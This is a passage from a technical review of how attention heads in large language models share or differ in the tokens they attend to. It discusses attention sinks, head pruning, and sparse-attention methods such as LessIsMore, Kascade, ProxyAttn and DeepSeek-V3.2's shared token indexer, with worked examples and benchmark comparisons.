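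A head's sink weight can also change within a single answer. Yao and Wang (2025), in *Learn from the Past*, plotted it for one head in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over about 1,000 generated tokens, and it swung repeatedly between high and low. To save computation, they skipped a head's attention calculation whenever they estimated that the sink held more than 85 per cent of the head's weight, and substituted the average of its value vectors. This saved 12 per cent of the head computation, and the score on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, stayed at 38.9. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the score fell to 36.7. This suggests that heads with somewhat weaker sinks still contribute, though one benchmark can't fix the boundary precisely.

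In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads with a consistently strong sink are dispensable by removing heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high average weight on the opening marker almost never affected accuracy on MMLU, while removing other heads sometimes lowered it.

Removing many heads at once did more harm, so a head may be dispensable only while the others remain. When Sok and colleagues pruned 12.5 per cent of Qwen3-4B in order of sink weight, its average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9 to 64.3 per cent. With 25 per cent pruned from Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 67.3 to 63.1, MMLU fell from 65.3 to 52.4, and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

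First-token weight is also a poor way to find all the idle heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 criteria for choosing which heads to set to zero for each input, testing them in 14 models. They could zero an average of 4.6 per cent of heads using first-token weight, and 12.2 per cent using other criteria, before MMLU accuracy moved more than 1 per cent from its original level. In the base OLMo-2 model, the two figures were 0.4 and 8.3 per cent. The most reliable criterion was the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer.

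This partly explains why Sok and colleagues had more success with sink weight. They tested no OLMo models, and they compared sink weight with criteria based on the sizes of weights and activations, not with output length. In three of the Llama and Qwen models that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, first-token weight was the best criterion, though only by a small margin.

Some heads with a strong sink also influence the answer. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports ablations of individual heads in models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing a head with a sink weight of 0.70 improved overall performance by 0.7 per cent, while removing others with similar sink weights made it worse. The paper suggests that the sink's value vectors carry functional information in these models.

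Most of these tests used short multiple-choice questions. A head that retrieves an earlier result only once in several thousand steps could appear idle in all of them and still matter in a long reasoning trace.

### How sinks distort comparisons between heads

Suppose that two heads each give weight w to the first token and the rest to one other token, which is different for each head. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no token in common. For these two heads it is

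cosine = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The similarity is 0.5 when w = 0.5 and 0.99 when w = 0.9. At w = 0.9 the heads appear almost identical, even though they attend to entirely different content. Excluding the first token reduces their similarity to 0.

Yao and Wang report a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They grouped heads by sink weight in steps of 5 percentage points, summed each group's attention over many generation steps, and compared the groups' patterns. The similarities between patterns shifted markedly once the sink weight passed 90 per cent. They attribute the shift to the little attention left over in such heads, which is spread more evenly and so blurs the patterns seen in more active heads. If they are right, the problem also affects the attention recorded for tokens other than the first.

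For this reason, deleting the first token and rescaling the remaining weights corrects the mean backward distance but is not always enough. In a head with a sink weight of 0.95, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 20. Differences too small to affect the output then count as much as those in a fully active head. Top-k sets have the same weakness because they ignore the size of the weights, so nearly all of an idle head's set comes from ranking tiny weights. If 16 of a layer's 32 heads are idle at some step, only 120 of the 496 possible pairs consist of two active heads, and an average over all pairs would mostly reflect pairs that include an idle head.

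A fairer comparison would leave out heads whose output is very small at the step in question, or weight each head by the size of its output. This matters more in models with gates, where the sink no longer shows that a head is idle. In Qiu and colleagues' best design, the average gate value was only 0.116.

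## Do the heads of a reasoning model attend to the same tokens?

The heads largely attend to the same tokens, according to Yang and colleagues. In their summary for general readers, they write that the words worth re-reading are mostly the same across the model's internal mechanisms and change only slowly.

Some evidence that heads attend to the same tokens comes from pictures showing which tokens each head weighs most. Other evidence comes from LessIsMore, a sparse-attention method that gives all heads the same small set of tokens and performs nearly as well as full attention on hard mathematics problems. But a shared set can work well even when heads attend to different tokens, so the method's performance is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems.

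### Overlap in layer 4

The main figure shows which tokens the heads in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B attend to, 20,000 tokens into a problem from the 2024 AIME contest. Each row is one of the layer's 32 heads, and dark marks show the roughly 4,000 tokens that head weights most. Where heads attend to the same tokens, the marks form vertical bands. Yang and colleagues outline some bands that span the four heads of a KV group and others that span all 32.

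Shared keys within a KV group and a preference for recent tokens across all heads can partly explain both kinds of band, and neither has anything to do with reasoning. The pictures come with no overlap percentage to compare with the roughly 37 per cent that a preference for recent tokens could produce by itself.

The pictures also cover very little of the model. Yang and colleagues added pictures for AIME-25 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but these again show layer 4 of Qwen3-8B. Pictures of an early layer could easily miss the heads that differ most, such as receiver heads, which are mostly in late layers in Bogdan and colleagues' main model.

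The paper's hardware measurements allow a rough estimate of the overlap within a KV group. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. With 16,384 stored tokens, the chip had to load 8.38 MB for full attention, which is the size of one KV group's keys and values at 512 bytes per token. When heads chose about 2,000 tokens each, it had to load 2.34 MB, or about 4,570 different tokens. Four identical sets of 2,048 tokens would contain 2,048 different tokens, and four random sets would contain

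16,384 × (1 − (1 − 2,048 / 16,384)⁴) ≈ 6,780.

The token choices of heads in a group would then be roughly midway between identical and random. However, the paper lists the same 2.34 MB for two other methods that choose tokens differently, so the number may be an estimate rather than a measurement of real choices.

### How LessIsMore builds one set for all heads

LessIsMore modifies *TidalDecode*, an earlier method by the same two lead authors (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *TidalDecode* started from the finding that neighbouring layers attend to many of the same tokens, so a model need not choose tokens again in every layer. The overlap is much smaller between layers that are far apart. In Llama-3-8B, with 100,000 stored tokens, choosing tokens once in an early layer captured on average less than 20 per cent of the 256 tokens most important to later layers. Choosing again in layer 13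 raised this to almost 40 per cent.

TidalDecode therefore selects tokens twice. In Qwen3-8B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 35, layers 0 to 2 use full attention. Layer 2 also selects the tokens with the highest scores, and layers 3 to 11 read only those. Layer 12, the re-selection layer, uses full attention again and selects the tokens for layers 13 to 35. The heads in 32 of the 36 layers thus work only with tokens that an earlier layer selected. When the task was to find a fact in a long text, TidalDecode could ignore over 99.9 per cent of the tokens without losing accuracy, but on AIME-24 it had to read more than half of them to keep its accuracy.

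LessIsMore keeps this schedule but changes how the two selection layers choose tokens. With a budget of K tokens, it reserves a quarter for the most recent ones. It then ranks the older tokens by attention score within each head and takes the top 0.75K from each. It merges these into one list ordered by rank, so that every head's top-ranked token comes before any head's second-ranked token. After removing repeats, it keeps the first 0.75K tokens and adds the recent ones. All heads in the following layers attend to this set.

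A case with three heads, ten tokens and a budget of four can be worked by hand. Suppose the attention weights are these:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 10 (the latest) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| The other four together | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

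The method reserves one of the four places for token 10. The candidates from heads 1 and 2 are tokens 2, 5 and 7, in that order, and those from head 3 are 8, 3 and 7. Taking each head's first candidate, then each second, then each third, and skipping repeats gives the list 2, 8, 5, 3, 7. The first three fill the remaining places, so the shared set is tokens 2, 5, 8 and 10.

Token 7 is left out although it is the only candidate common to all three heads, while token 8 is included because of a single head. This happens because the merging takes tokens from each head in turn, rather than favouring those the heads have in common. Averaging the weights over heads would have chosen token 7 over token 5. With a budget of 2,000 tokens in Qwen3-8B, the 32 heads fill 1,500 places, so at least the top 46 tokens from each head are included, even if no two heads have any in common.

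Those 46 tokens can matter a lot, because most heads concentrate their attention. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Kascade* that 256 tokens, about a tenth of the text, received 95 per cent of the attention weight in almost all heads of Llama-3.1-8B outside the first layer. This explains how Yang and colleagues can say that their method does not assume identical heads. The method allows heads to differ, as long as each needs only a few tokens of its own.

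*LatentIndex* offers a statistic that would measure the cost of sharing directly. *LatentIndex* (2026), a paper on selecting tokens in models whose heads share one selection by design, divides the weight that a head gives to the shared set S by the weight it gives to its own best set of the same size, T_h, and averages the result over all H heads:

(1/H) Σ_h recall_h(S) / recall_h(T_h)

In the example, the heads' recall is 0.77, 0.70 and 0.69 with the shared set and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92 with their own best sets, so the statistic is 0.79. A value near 1 across the layers of Qwen3-8B would be much better evidence of overlap than pictures of one layer. Like other averages over heads, however, the statistic can hide poor recall in a single head. If one head in 32 had zero recall with the shared set and the others lost nothing, it would still be 0.97.

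### Accuracy on AIME-24

Yang and colleagues compared LessIsMore with TidalDecode and two other sparse methods, Quest and SeerAttention-R. Quest estimates the importance of whole blocks of tokens, and SeerAttention-R trains an extra component to select them. With full attention, Qwen3-8B scored 74.5 per cent and its traces averaged 14,800 tokens. Its results with each sparse method are below, with average trace lengths in brackets, in thousands of tokens.

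| Method | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 18.2% (30.0) | 46.7% (22.9) | 49.6% (19.6) |
| TidalDecode | 53.3% (17.4) | 70.0% (16.9) | 71.3% (15.9) |
| SeerAttention-R | 58.2% (19.8) | 71.4% (16.3) | 74.1% (15.3) |
| LessIsMore | 73.8% (15.8) | 75.8% (14.8) | 76.7% (15.1) |

With 2,000 tokens, LessIsMore's shared set beat TidalDecode's separate sets by 20 points and came within a point of full attention. Each LessIsMore and TidalDecode score is an average over 16 answers to each of 30 problems, so the random error is about 2 points and the 20-point gap is far too large to be chance. At the largest budget, LessIsMore beat full attention by two points, but that lead could be chance, so it is no evidence that a shared set improves reasoning.

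With 2,000 tokens, the model's traces were also longer than with full attention, by 18 per cent under TidalDecode and 7 per cent under LessIsMore. Yang and colleagues suggest that accumulated selection errors may make the model reason redundantly. If so, the longer traces can offset part of the time that a sparse method saves at each step.

LessIsMore also lost little accuracy in other reasoning models when its token budget was reduced. Cutting the budget from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 lowered AIME-24 accuracy from 73.1 to 71.5 per cent in Qwen3-4B, from 80.1 to 78.6 in Qwen3-14B and from 45.1 to 43.2 in the reasoning version of Llama.

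### The effect of the re-selection layer

The choice of re-selection layer mattered as much as the choice of method. Yang and colleagues tried several layers in Qwen3-8B, this time with 64 answers per problem:

| Re-selection layer | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| 12 | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| 18 | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| 30 | 63.2% | 75.3% |

They had picked layer 12 beforehand by running TidalDecode on a simple retrieval test, so they did not tune the choice of layer to favour LessIsMore. A shared set chosen once, in layer 2, scored 58.0 per cent with 2,000 tokens, while TidalDecode scored 53.3 per cent even though it chose again in layer 12.

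These results limit how far the heads can be said to share tokens. If the same tokens mattered to every head in the model, a set chosen in layer 2 would work as well for layer 30 as for layer 3. *IndexCache* (2026) measured the overlap between layers in a model with 30 billion parameters, in which each layer selects one set of tokens for all its heads. Adjacent layers shared 70 to 100 per cent of their tokens, but early and late layers shared 40 per cent or less. The best layers for reusing a selection did not match the clusters of layers with high overlap. *IndexCache* attributes the mismatch to the overlap measure, which counts how many tokens two layers share but ignores which ones differ. Measures of overlap between heads have the same limitation.

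### Why separate sets did worse

By definition, no set of the same size can have higher recall for a head than the head's own top-k set in the layer where that set is selected. The shared set's advantage must therefore arise elsewhere, most likely in the layers that reuse the selection.

When heads keep separate sets of tokens, the simplest way to pass them on is by head number, so head 1 of layer 13 inherits the set that head 1 of layer 12 chose. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that nothing in the transformer makes head 1 of one layer resemble head 1 of another. *LycheeDecode* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five tokens of same-numbered heads in the last two layers of Llama-3. One pair shared all five tokens and another shared none, though the comparison used only a single short riddle.

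The three-head example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that the next layer has heads with exactly the same three attention patterns, but in a different order. Head 1 now has the old pattern of head 3, head 2 that of head 1, and head 3 that of head 2. The heads' recall then depends on how they inherit:

| Inherited set | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the head with the same number | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
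| The shared set | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| From the head with the same pattern | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The shared set works much better than separate sets passed on by head number, because it includes tokens useful to every head. This is true even though the tokens head 3 attended to most in the first layer were almost useless to the other two heads. Separate sets work best of all when each is passed to the right head.

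An ablation by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They measured recall for three schemes: LessIsMore, a separate token set for each head, and a scheme in which all heads of a KV group use the set of one randomly chosen head. LessIsMore had clearly higher recall when the model selected tokens only in layer 2, but the simpler schemes were competitive when it selected in every layer. Yang and colleagues regard the simpler schemes as overfitted to a single layer, though it is equally fair to say that separate choices work well until other layers have to reuse them. The random scheme's results are also a sign of real overlap within KV groups, since one head's choice worked fairly well for the other three.

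Deshmukh and colleagues tested the idea on AIME-24. Their method, Kascade, selects tokens in five layers and gives each KV group its own set. Before use, it works out which group in a selection layer best matches each group in the layers that inherit, using a separate collection of questions. They also ran a version in which all heads share one set based on their average attention weights, and their own implementation of LessIsMore. Each method could read a tenth of the text so far. The accuracies are averages over eight runs:

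| Method | Qwen3-8B | Reasoning version of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| LessIsMore | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| Kascade, one set for all heads | 65.8% | 41.3% |
| Kascade, matched sets | 70.4% | 47.9% |
| Full attention | 73.8% | 50.4% |

LessIsMore did much worse here than in its own paper, partly because the budget was tighter. A budget of a tenth of the text is less than 2,000 tokens until the trace reaches 20,000, and Qwen3-8B's traces under LessIsMore averaged 17,900 tokens.

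The comparison between the two versions of Kascade is cleaner, because they differ mainly in whether heads share a set. Matched sets scored 4.6 and 6.7 points higher. Each score is based on 240 answers, so the random error of such a difference is about 4 points. Neither result is conclusive alone, but they agree. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs and mostly short answers, the shared set scored higher, by 0.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 with Qwen3-8B. Sharing across KV groups therefore seems to lower scores in long reasoning on a tight budget, but by little or nothing elsewhere. Both versions share sets within a group, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of doing that.

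Lin and colleagues also obtained a good result with separate sets of tokens, using a different method. A head can reuse the set selected by the head with the same number in an earlier layer, and training determines which heads do this and which attend to the whole text to select a new set. They allowed 32 key-value heads to select new sets, the same number as in TidalDecode. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that read half of the text at each step, their method averaged 44.2 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.2 for TidalDecode and 43.0 for full attention.

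They interpret this differently from Yang and colleagues because they, like Deshmukh and colleagues, describe TidalDecode as already forcing all heads in a layer to use one set of tokens. If that description is right, the 20-point gap on AIME-24 does not come from comparing shared and separate sets. The confusion may arise because the pseudocode in Yang and colleagues' TidalDecode paper has no index for heads. But *Less Is More*, which has the same lead authors, treats TidalDecode as selecting tokens for each head, and the higher memory use it reports for TidalDecode makes sense only if the selections are separate.

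### The recency window

LessIsMore also differs from TidalDecode in reserving a quarter of its budget for recent tokens, so the accuracy gap measures the effect of both changes together. Yang and colleagues varied the reserved share, but only on a single AIME-24 problem with a budget of 4,000 tokens. The model got the answer right with 25, 50 or 75 per cent reserved. It got the answer wrong with nothing reserved, as it did under TidalDecode, even though the shared set had higher recall than TidalDecode.

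Sharing therefore raised recall independently of the window, at least on this problem. It is unclear how much sharing contributed to accuracy. Qwen3-8B gets about a quarter of its AIME-24 answers wrong even with full attention, so one right or wrong answer is very weak evidence. Running the whole benchmark with a shared set and no window, and again with separate sets and a window, would distinguish the two effects.

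### Gains in models that do not reason

Yang and colleagues present the overlap as a feature of reasoning tasks, but LessIsMore also beat TidalDecode in ordinary language models. When Llama-3-8B had to find a password hidden in a text of 100,000 tokens while reading only 32 tokens at a time, it succeeded in 98 per cent of cases with LessIsMore and 86 per cent with TidalDecode. On five LongBench tasks, the same model averaged 43.8 with LessIsMore and 40.9 with TidalDecode, both with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 44.1 with full attention.

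LongChat-7B found the password in a 10,000-token text in 92 per cent of cases with LessIsMore and 73 per cent with TidalDecode, though both methods reached 98 per cent by 128 tokens. Every head in this older model has its own keys and values, so the benefit of a shared set can't depend entirely on KV groups.

These gains could mean that heads overlap in language models generally, and Wang and colleagues found high overlap on long prompts. The gains could also mean that a shared set corrects faulty inheritance between layers in any model.

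The password test suggests another reason why a shared set can be so small. If LessIsMore reserved its usual quarter of the 32-token budget, 24 places were left for tokens selected by the heads. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 heads, so their top choices could not all fit if every one was different. But heads dominated by an attention sink would all select the first token in the sequence, which takes up at most one place. The other places would then be free for tokens selected by the few heads that attend to the password.

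## Does the overlap hold in other models, and what still differs between heads?

Wang and colleagues found high overlap between heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces. They gave it a text of about 8,000 tokens with a fact hidden in it. In each layer, they measured how much of one head's attention fell on the 1,024 tokens that another head attended to most. This share was very high in every layer except the first, whereas a head that spread its attention evenly would give any 1,024 tokens about 12.5 per cent. In the first layer, heads spread their attention so widely that no set of 1,024 tokens could receive much of it.

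Attention sinks can't explain all of this, because substantial overlap remained when Wang and colleagues removed the sink tokens and rescaled the other weights. A common preference for recent tokens could still explain part of it. The task also favours overlap, because its single hidden fact is the obvious target for attention. A reasoning trace, by contrast, contains many earlier results, and different heads could use different ones at the same moment.

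### One ranking, different breadths

Wang and colleagues also averaged the attention weights of all heads and ranked the tokens by this average. The top tokens in this shared ranking received almost as much of a head's attention as the same number of top tokens in the head's own ranking. The heads differed mainly in how far down the ranking their attention extended.

Take two heads that rank eight tokens in the same order:

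| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow head | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Broad head | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The narrow head and the broad head have identical top-k sets for every k, so their overlap is always 100 per cent. But the top two tokens hold 0.90 of the narrow head's attention and only 0.37 of the broad head's. The broad head needs seven tokens to reach 0.90.

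Heads can rank tokens in the same order and still need different numbers of reads. If a sparse method is limited to eight reads in total, giving each head four yields a recall of 0.98 for the narrow head and 0.65 for the broad one. Giving the narrow head two and the broad head six yields 0.90 and 0.85.

Wang and colleagues' method, ProxyAttn, averages the queries and keys of a group of heads to make one "proxy" head, whose attention ranks blocks of tokens for the whole group. The method then estimates how many blocks each real head needs from the attention of the last few positions, and gives the head that many from the top of the ranking. With one proxy for all 32 heads of a layer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.2 on RULER while skipping 69 per cent of the attention computation, against 89.5 with full attention. When every head got the same number of blocks, accuracy fell sooner as the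 method skipped more computation.

Other models needed more than one proxy or lost some accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies per layer. Its 28 heads are divided into four KV groups, so that is one proxy per group, and the result is not evidence that groups share a ranking. Llama-3.1-70B scored 62.2 on texts of 128,000 tokens with a single proxy for 64 heads, against 65.0 with full attention. The shared ranking was still useful, since two other sparse methods scored 60.3 and 58.6.

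ProxyAttn selects tokens only while the model processes the prompt. The model then uses full attention for every token it generates, so these scores provide little evidence about what heads need during a long reasoning trace.

### How much breadth varies

In *S-HPLB*, a paper on dividing heads between GPUs, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how broadly each head spreads its attention. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 32,000 tokens from a collection of books and computed the share of each head's attention that fell on the 4,096 tokens it attended to most. This share varied considerably between heads.

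This doesn't contradict a shared ranking, because the measure doesn't depend on which tokens a head weights most. A third head with the narrow head's weights in reverse order would also have a recall of 0.90 with its own top two tokens, 8 and 7, which are the last two in the other heads' ranking.

However, very high overlap for all pairs of heads and large differences in recall can't both hold in the same layer on the same text. Both studies used sets of about an eighth of the text, and a head's own top set holds at least as much of its attention as any other set of that size. If that set holds only half of the head's attention, Wang and colleagues' overlap score can't exceed 0.5 for that head, whichever head supplies the tokens.

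The texts may explain the difference. The book was four times as long as the text with one hidden fact to find, and it gave each head more to attend to. Deshmukh and colleagues found such concentrated attention in almost all heads on texts that averaged only 2,300 tokens. Heads may look more alike on short, simple inputs than on long, varied ones.

A head's breadth seems to be stable across tasks. Liu and colleagues measured the budget each head needed to reach a recall of 0.9 on classification, generation and reasoning tasks of different lengths, and found that this budget was highly stable as a proportion of the text. This is a modest form of specialisation, since it distinguishes heads by their patterns without assigning them a function.

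Because breadth is stable, Liu and colleagues could set the budgets in advance. They gave all heads equal budgets, then repeatedly moved some of the budget from the narrowest head to the broadest until this no longer helped. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 75.9 on RULER with these budgets, compared with 76.4 with full attention and 73.3 with the best other sparse method they tested. The budgets vary so much that dividing one layer's heads between four chips in the usual order left the chips' workloads imbalanced by up to 2.78 times.

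### Do heads favour the same tokens?

Researchers disagree about how heads rank tokens. In *Token Sparse Attention*, Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Wang and colleagues used. They report that different heads rank tokens differently and argue that a shared set of tokens inevitably leaves out some that certain heads need.

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the sets. Suppose that two heads give all their attention to the same ten tokens. Head C gives 0.18 to each of tokens 1 to 5 and 0.02 to each of tokens 6 to 10, and head D does the reverse. Each head's top 1,024 set contains all ten tokens, so it collects all of the other head's attention. If the sets hold only five tokens, they have no tokens in common, and head C's set collects only 0.1 of head D's attention. Two heads can therefore score highly at 1,024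 tokens even if they give most of their attention to different tokens.

Comparing complete rankings can instead overstate the differences between heads. Most tokens in a long text receive almost no attention, and their order can differ greatly between heads without affecting what the heads pass on. Measuring overlap at several set sizes, from ten tokens to a thousand, would distinguish these possibilities. Deshmukh and colleagues' results on AIME-24 suggest that the tokens receiving the most attention do differ between heads, because matched sets did better than one shared set when the budget was small.

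The sparse method of Jo and colleagues is almost the reverse of ProxyAttn. It ranks tokens separately for each head but keeps the same number for every head in a layer. On RULER, the Llama model averaged 87.0 both with this method and with full attention. This doesn't show that the heads needed separate sets, because a shared set might also do little harm when so little attention is removed. The method leaves half of the layers untouched, and in each of the others it drops only the least important tokens, which together hold about 0.5 per cent of the estimated attention.

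### Models trained with one set for all heads

In DeepSeek-V3.2, all heads of a layer have to use the same 2,048 tokens. An indexer with small heads of its own selects them. For the newest position t and each earlier token s, it computes a score:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q(t, j) is the query of indexer head j, and k(s) is a key that all indexer heads share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight w(t, j), which the model computes from the newest token, determines how much indexer head j counts at this step.

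Suppose that two indexer heads have weights 0.8 and 0.5. If their dot products with token A are 3 and −2, and those with token B are 1 and 4, the scores are:

Token A: 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.4

Token B: 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.8

Token B ranks higher. The indexer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The heads don't use those scores when they weigh the selected tokens, so two heads can still weigh the same tokens very differently.

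DeepSeek chose a shared set for speed, not because it had found that the heads were alike. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, efficient computation requires many query heads to use the same stored entry.

DeepSeek converted an existing model with full attention, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to reproduce the attention weights summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In this second stage, the main model learned only from predicting the next token, while the indexer learned only from matching the heads' attention within the selected set.

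DeepSeek published these scores for the experimental version of the model, in reasoning mode and without tools:

| Benchmark | Full attention | One set per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
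| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 2,046 | 2,121 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.1 | 74.5 |

Five scores fell and two rose, mostly by small amounts. The drop on HMMT is less than one problem in 30. Five of the six scores on tests with tools, such as web search, rose slightly. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek aligned the two models' training to make the comparison fair, but the conversion gave the sparse model about 946 billion more training tokens, which could have hidden a small drop in performance.

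One set can therefore serve all heads in a strong reasoning model. This doesn't mean that the heads were naturally alike, for two reasons.

The first is that, as with LessIsMore, the shared set can include tokens that only one head attends to. In a layer with 128 heads and an indexer that reproduces their average attention perfectly, a token that gets a weight of 1/16 from one head and nothing from the other 127 has an average weight of 1/2,048. Since the averages sum to one, at most 2,048 tokens can have an average that high. A shared set of 2,048 tokens therefore contains every token to which any head gives at least 1/16 of its attention, even if each head gives its highest weight to a different token. The heads that lose more of their attention are those that spread it over many tokens that other heads ignore.

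The second reason is that the whole model could adapt during the 944 billion tokens of training. Heads may have learned to use tokens that the indexer selected for other heads, or some of their former work may have moved to other layers. Accuracy straight after the first stage would be a better test of the heads' natural similarity, because they would have to share a set of tokens without having adapted to it.

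Separate sets can work just as well. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 109 billion parameters in which each KV group selects its own 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Each head can use up to 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek's model, but each layer's 64 query heads are split into four groups, so the whole layer can use up to 8,192. The model that used this scheme for nearly all of its training scored 67.2 on MMLU and 77.7 on GSM8K, compared with 67.0 and 76.2 for a matching model with full attention.

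Like DeepSeek, Lai and colleagues converted a model with full attention. After additional training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. The two teams compared their designs with full attention, but not with each other's. Training the same model twice, once with one set per layer and once with one set per KV group, would show whether heads in different groups lose anything by sharing.

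### Overlap between layers

More is known about sharing between layers, including what happens before and after a model adapts to it. To measure how well layer b could reuse the tokens selected by an earlier layer a, Deshmukh and colleagues average the attention weights over the heads of each layer and take the top 256 tokens of each, T_a and T_b. If P_b(i) is the average weight that layer b gives to token i, then

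similarity(a, b) = Σ_{i in T_a} P_b(i) / Σ_{i in T_b} P_b(i)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most pairs of nearby layers scored above 0.98. The similarity generally fell as the distance between layers grew.

Because this score averages over heads first, it doesn't detect differences between them. Two layers with the same attention patterns in different heads would have a similarity of exactly 1. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore match heads by a second score, computed between individual heads, and several heads can inherit from the same one. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, inheritance by head number did worst. Matched heads kept their accuracy over a wider range of budgets than heads that shared one set.

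In *IndexCache*, adjacent layers of a model that uses DeepSeek's scheme shared 70 to 100 per cent of their selected tokens. This figure counts tokens without weighting them by attention. The texts had 200,000 tokens, so random sets of 2,048 would overlap by only about 1 per cent. Jo and colleagues compared a similar fraction, the top 1 per cent of tokens, in an ordinary Llama model and found only moderate overlap between adjacent layers. The higher overlap in *IndexCache* may therefore be partly due to its indexers, each of which learns from the combined attention of all heads in its layer.

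High similarity turned out to be a poor guide to which layers could share. *IndexCache* removes some layers' indexers and lets those layers reuse the latest earlier selection. The researchers first tried to choose the layers by similarity. For each pair, they computed the later layer's attention output with its own tokens and with the earlier layer's tokens, and compared the two outputs by their cosine. They then kept the half of the indexers that made the total similarity as high as possible. They also tried a search that removed one indexer at a time, always the one whose loss harmed the model's next-token predictions least. The averages on three long-text benchmarks were:

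| Indexers kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 54.0 |
| Every second one | 50.7 |
| Half, chosen by similarity | 49.8 |
| Half, chosen by prediction error | 54.0 |

Using similarity to choose which indexers to keep was no better than keeping every second one. *IndexCache* attributes this to measuring each layer in isolation. A reused set may lack a few critical tokens and still produce nearly the same output in that layer, but later layers build on the error.

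Deshmukh and colleagues also chose layers by similarity, yet their method came close to full attention on AIME-24. They scored each pair of layers by the token with the lowest similarity in a text, instead of the average over tokens, and gave more weight to layers whose attention changed the residual stream most. These precautions may explain the better result, though other choices of layers might have done equally well.

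Retraining made the choice of layers much less important. When *IndexCache* kept every fourth indexer without retraining, the average score on five long-text benchmarks fell from 50.2 to 43.0. In a model trained for this arrangement, the average was 50.6, compared with 51.0 with all indexers. During that training, each remaining indexer learned to match the average attention of all the layers that used its selection, while those layers adapted to the tokens they received. Layers that could not share a selection well at first had learned to do so. Heads in DeepSeek's model may have done the same. If so, the model's accuracy is weak evidence that its heads were alike beforehand.

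Even without retraining, scores dropped less on long reasoning than on long-text retrieval. With only every fourth indexer kept, the average on four reasoning and general benchmarks fell from 74.6 to 73.8, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 91.0 to 91.3. This is possibly because answers were limited to 64,000 tokens, while some of the long-text inputs had well over 100,000, so 2,048 tokens usually covered a larger part of a reasoning trace.

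However, sharing between layers has a limit. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) applied the same approach to DeepSeek-V3.2. Using a quarter of the indexers caused no clear loss on any of three long-text benchmarks, but using one in 32 lowered the LongBench v2 score by 29.8 points. Distillation, which trains one part of a model to imitate another, reduced that loss to 5.2 points.

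## How far back do heads look, and which older tokens do they return to?

Heads overlap partly because they share a preference for recent text, which Yang and colleagues call recency locality. They use the term in two senses. In the first, a token that draws heavy attention at one step keeps drawing it for many more. In the second, the newest tokens draw heavy attention whatever they contain. A head that attends for 200 steps to a definition 9,000 tokens back shows locality in the first sense but not the second. The figures they offer as evidence concern the second sense.

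### The recent window

In those pictures, which show layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, the latest tokens form a solid block in the heads' top-k sets. The block is about as long at step 25,000 as at step 10,000. Random selection would not produce this, because a set of 4,096 random tokens would contain about 419 of the latest 1,024 at step 10,000 but only about 168 at step 25,000.

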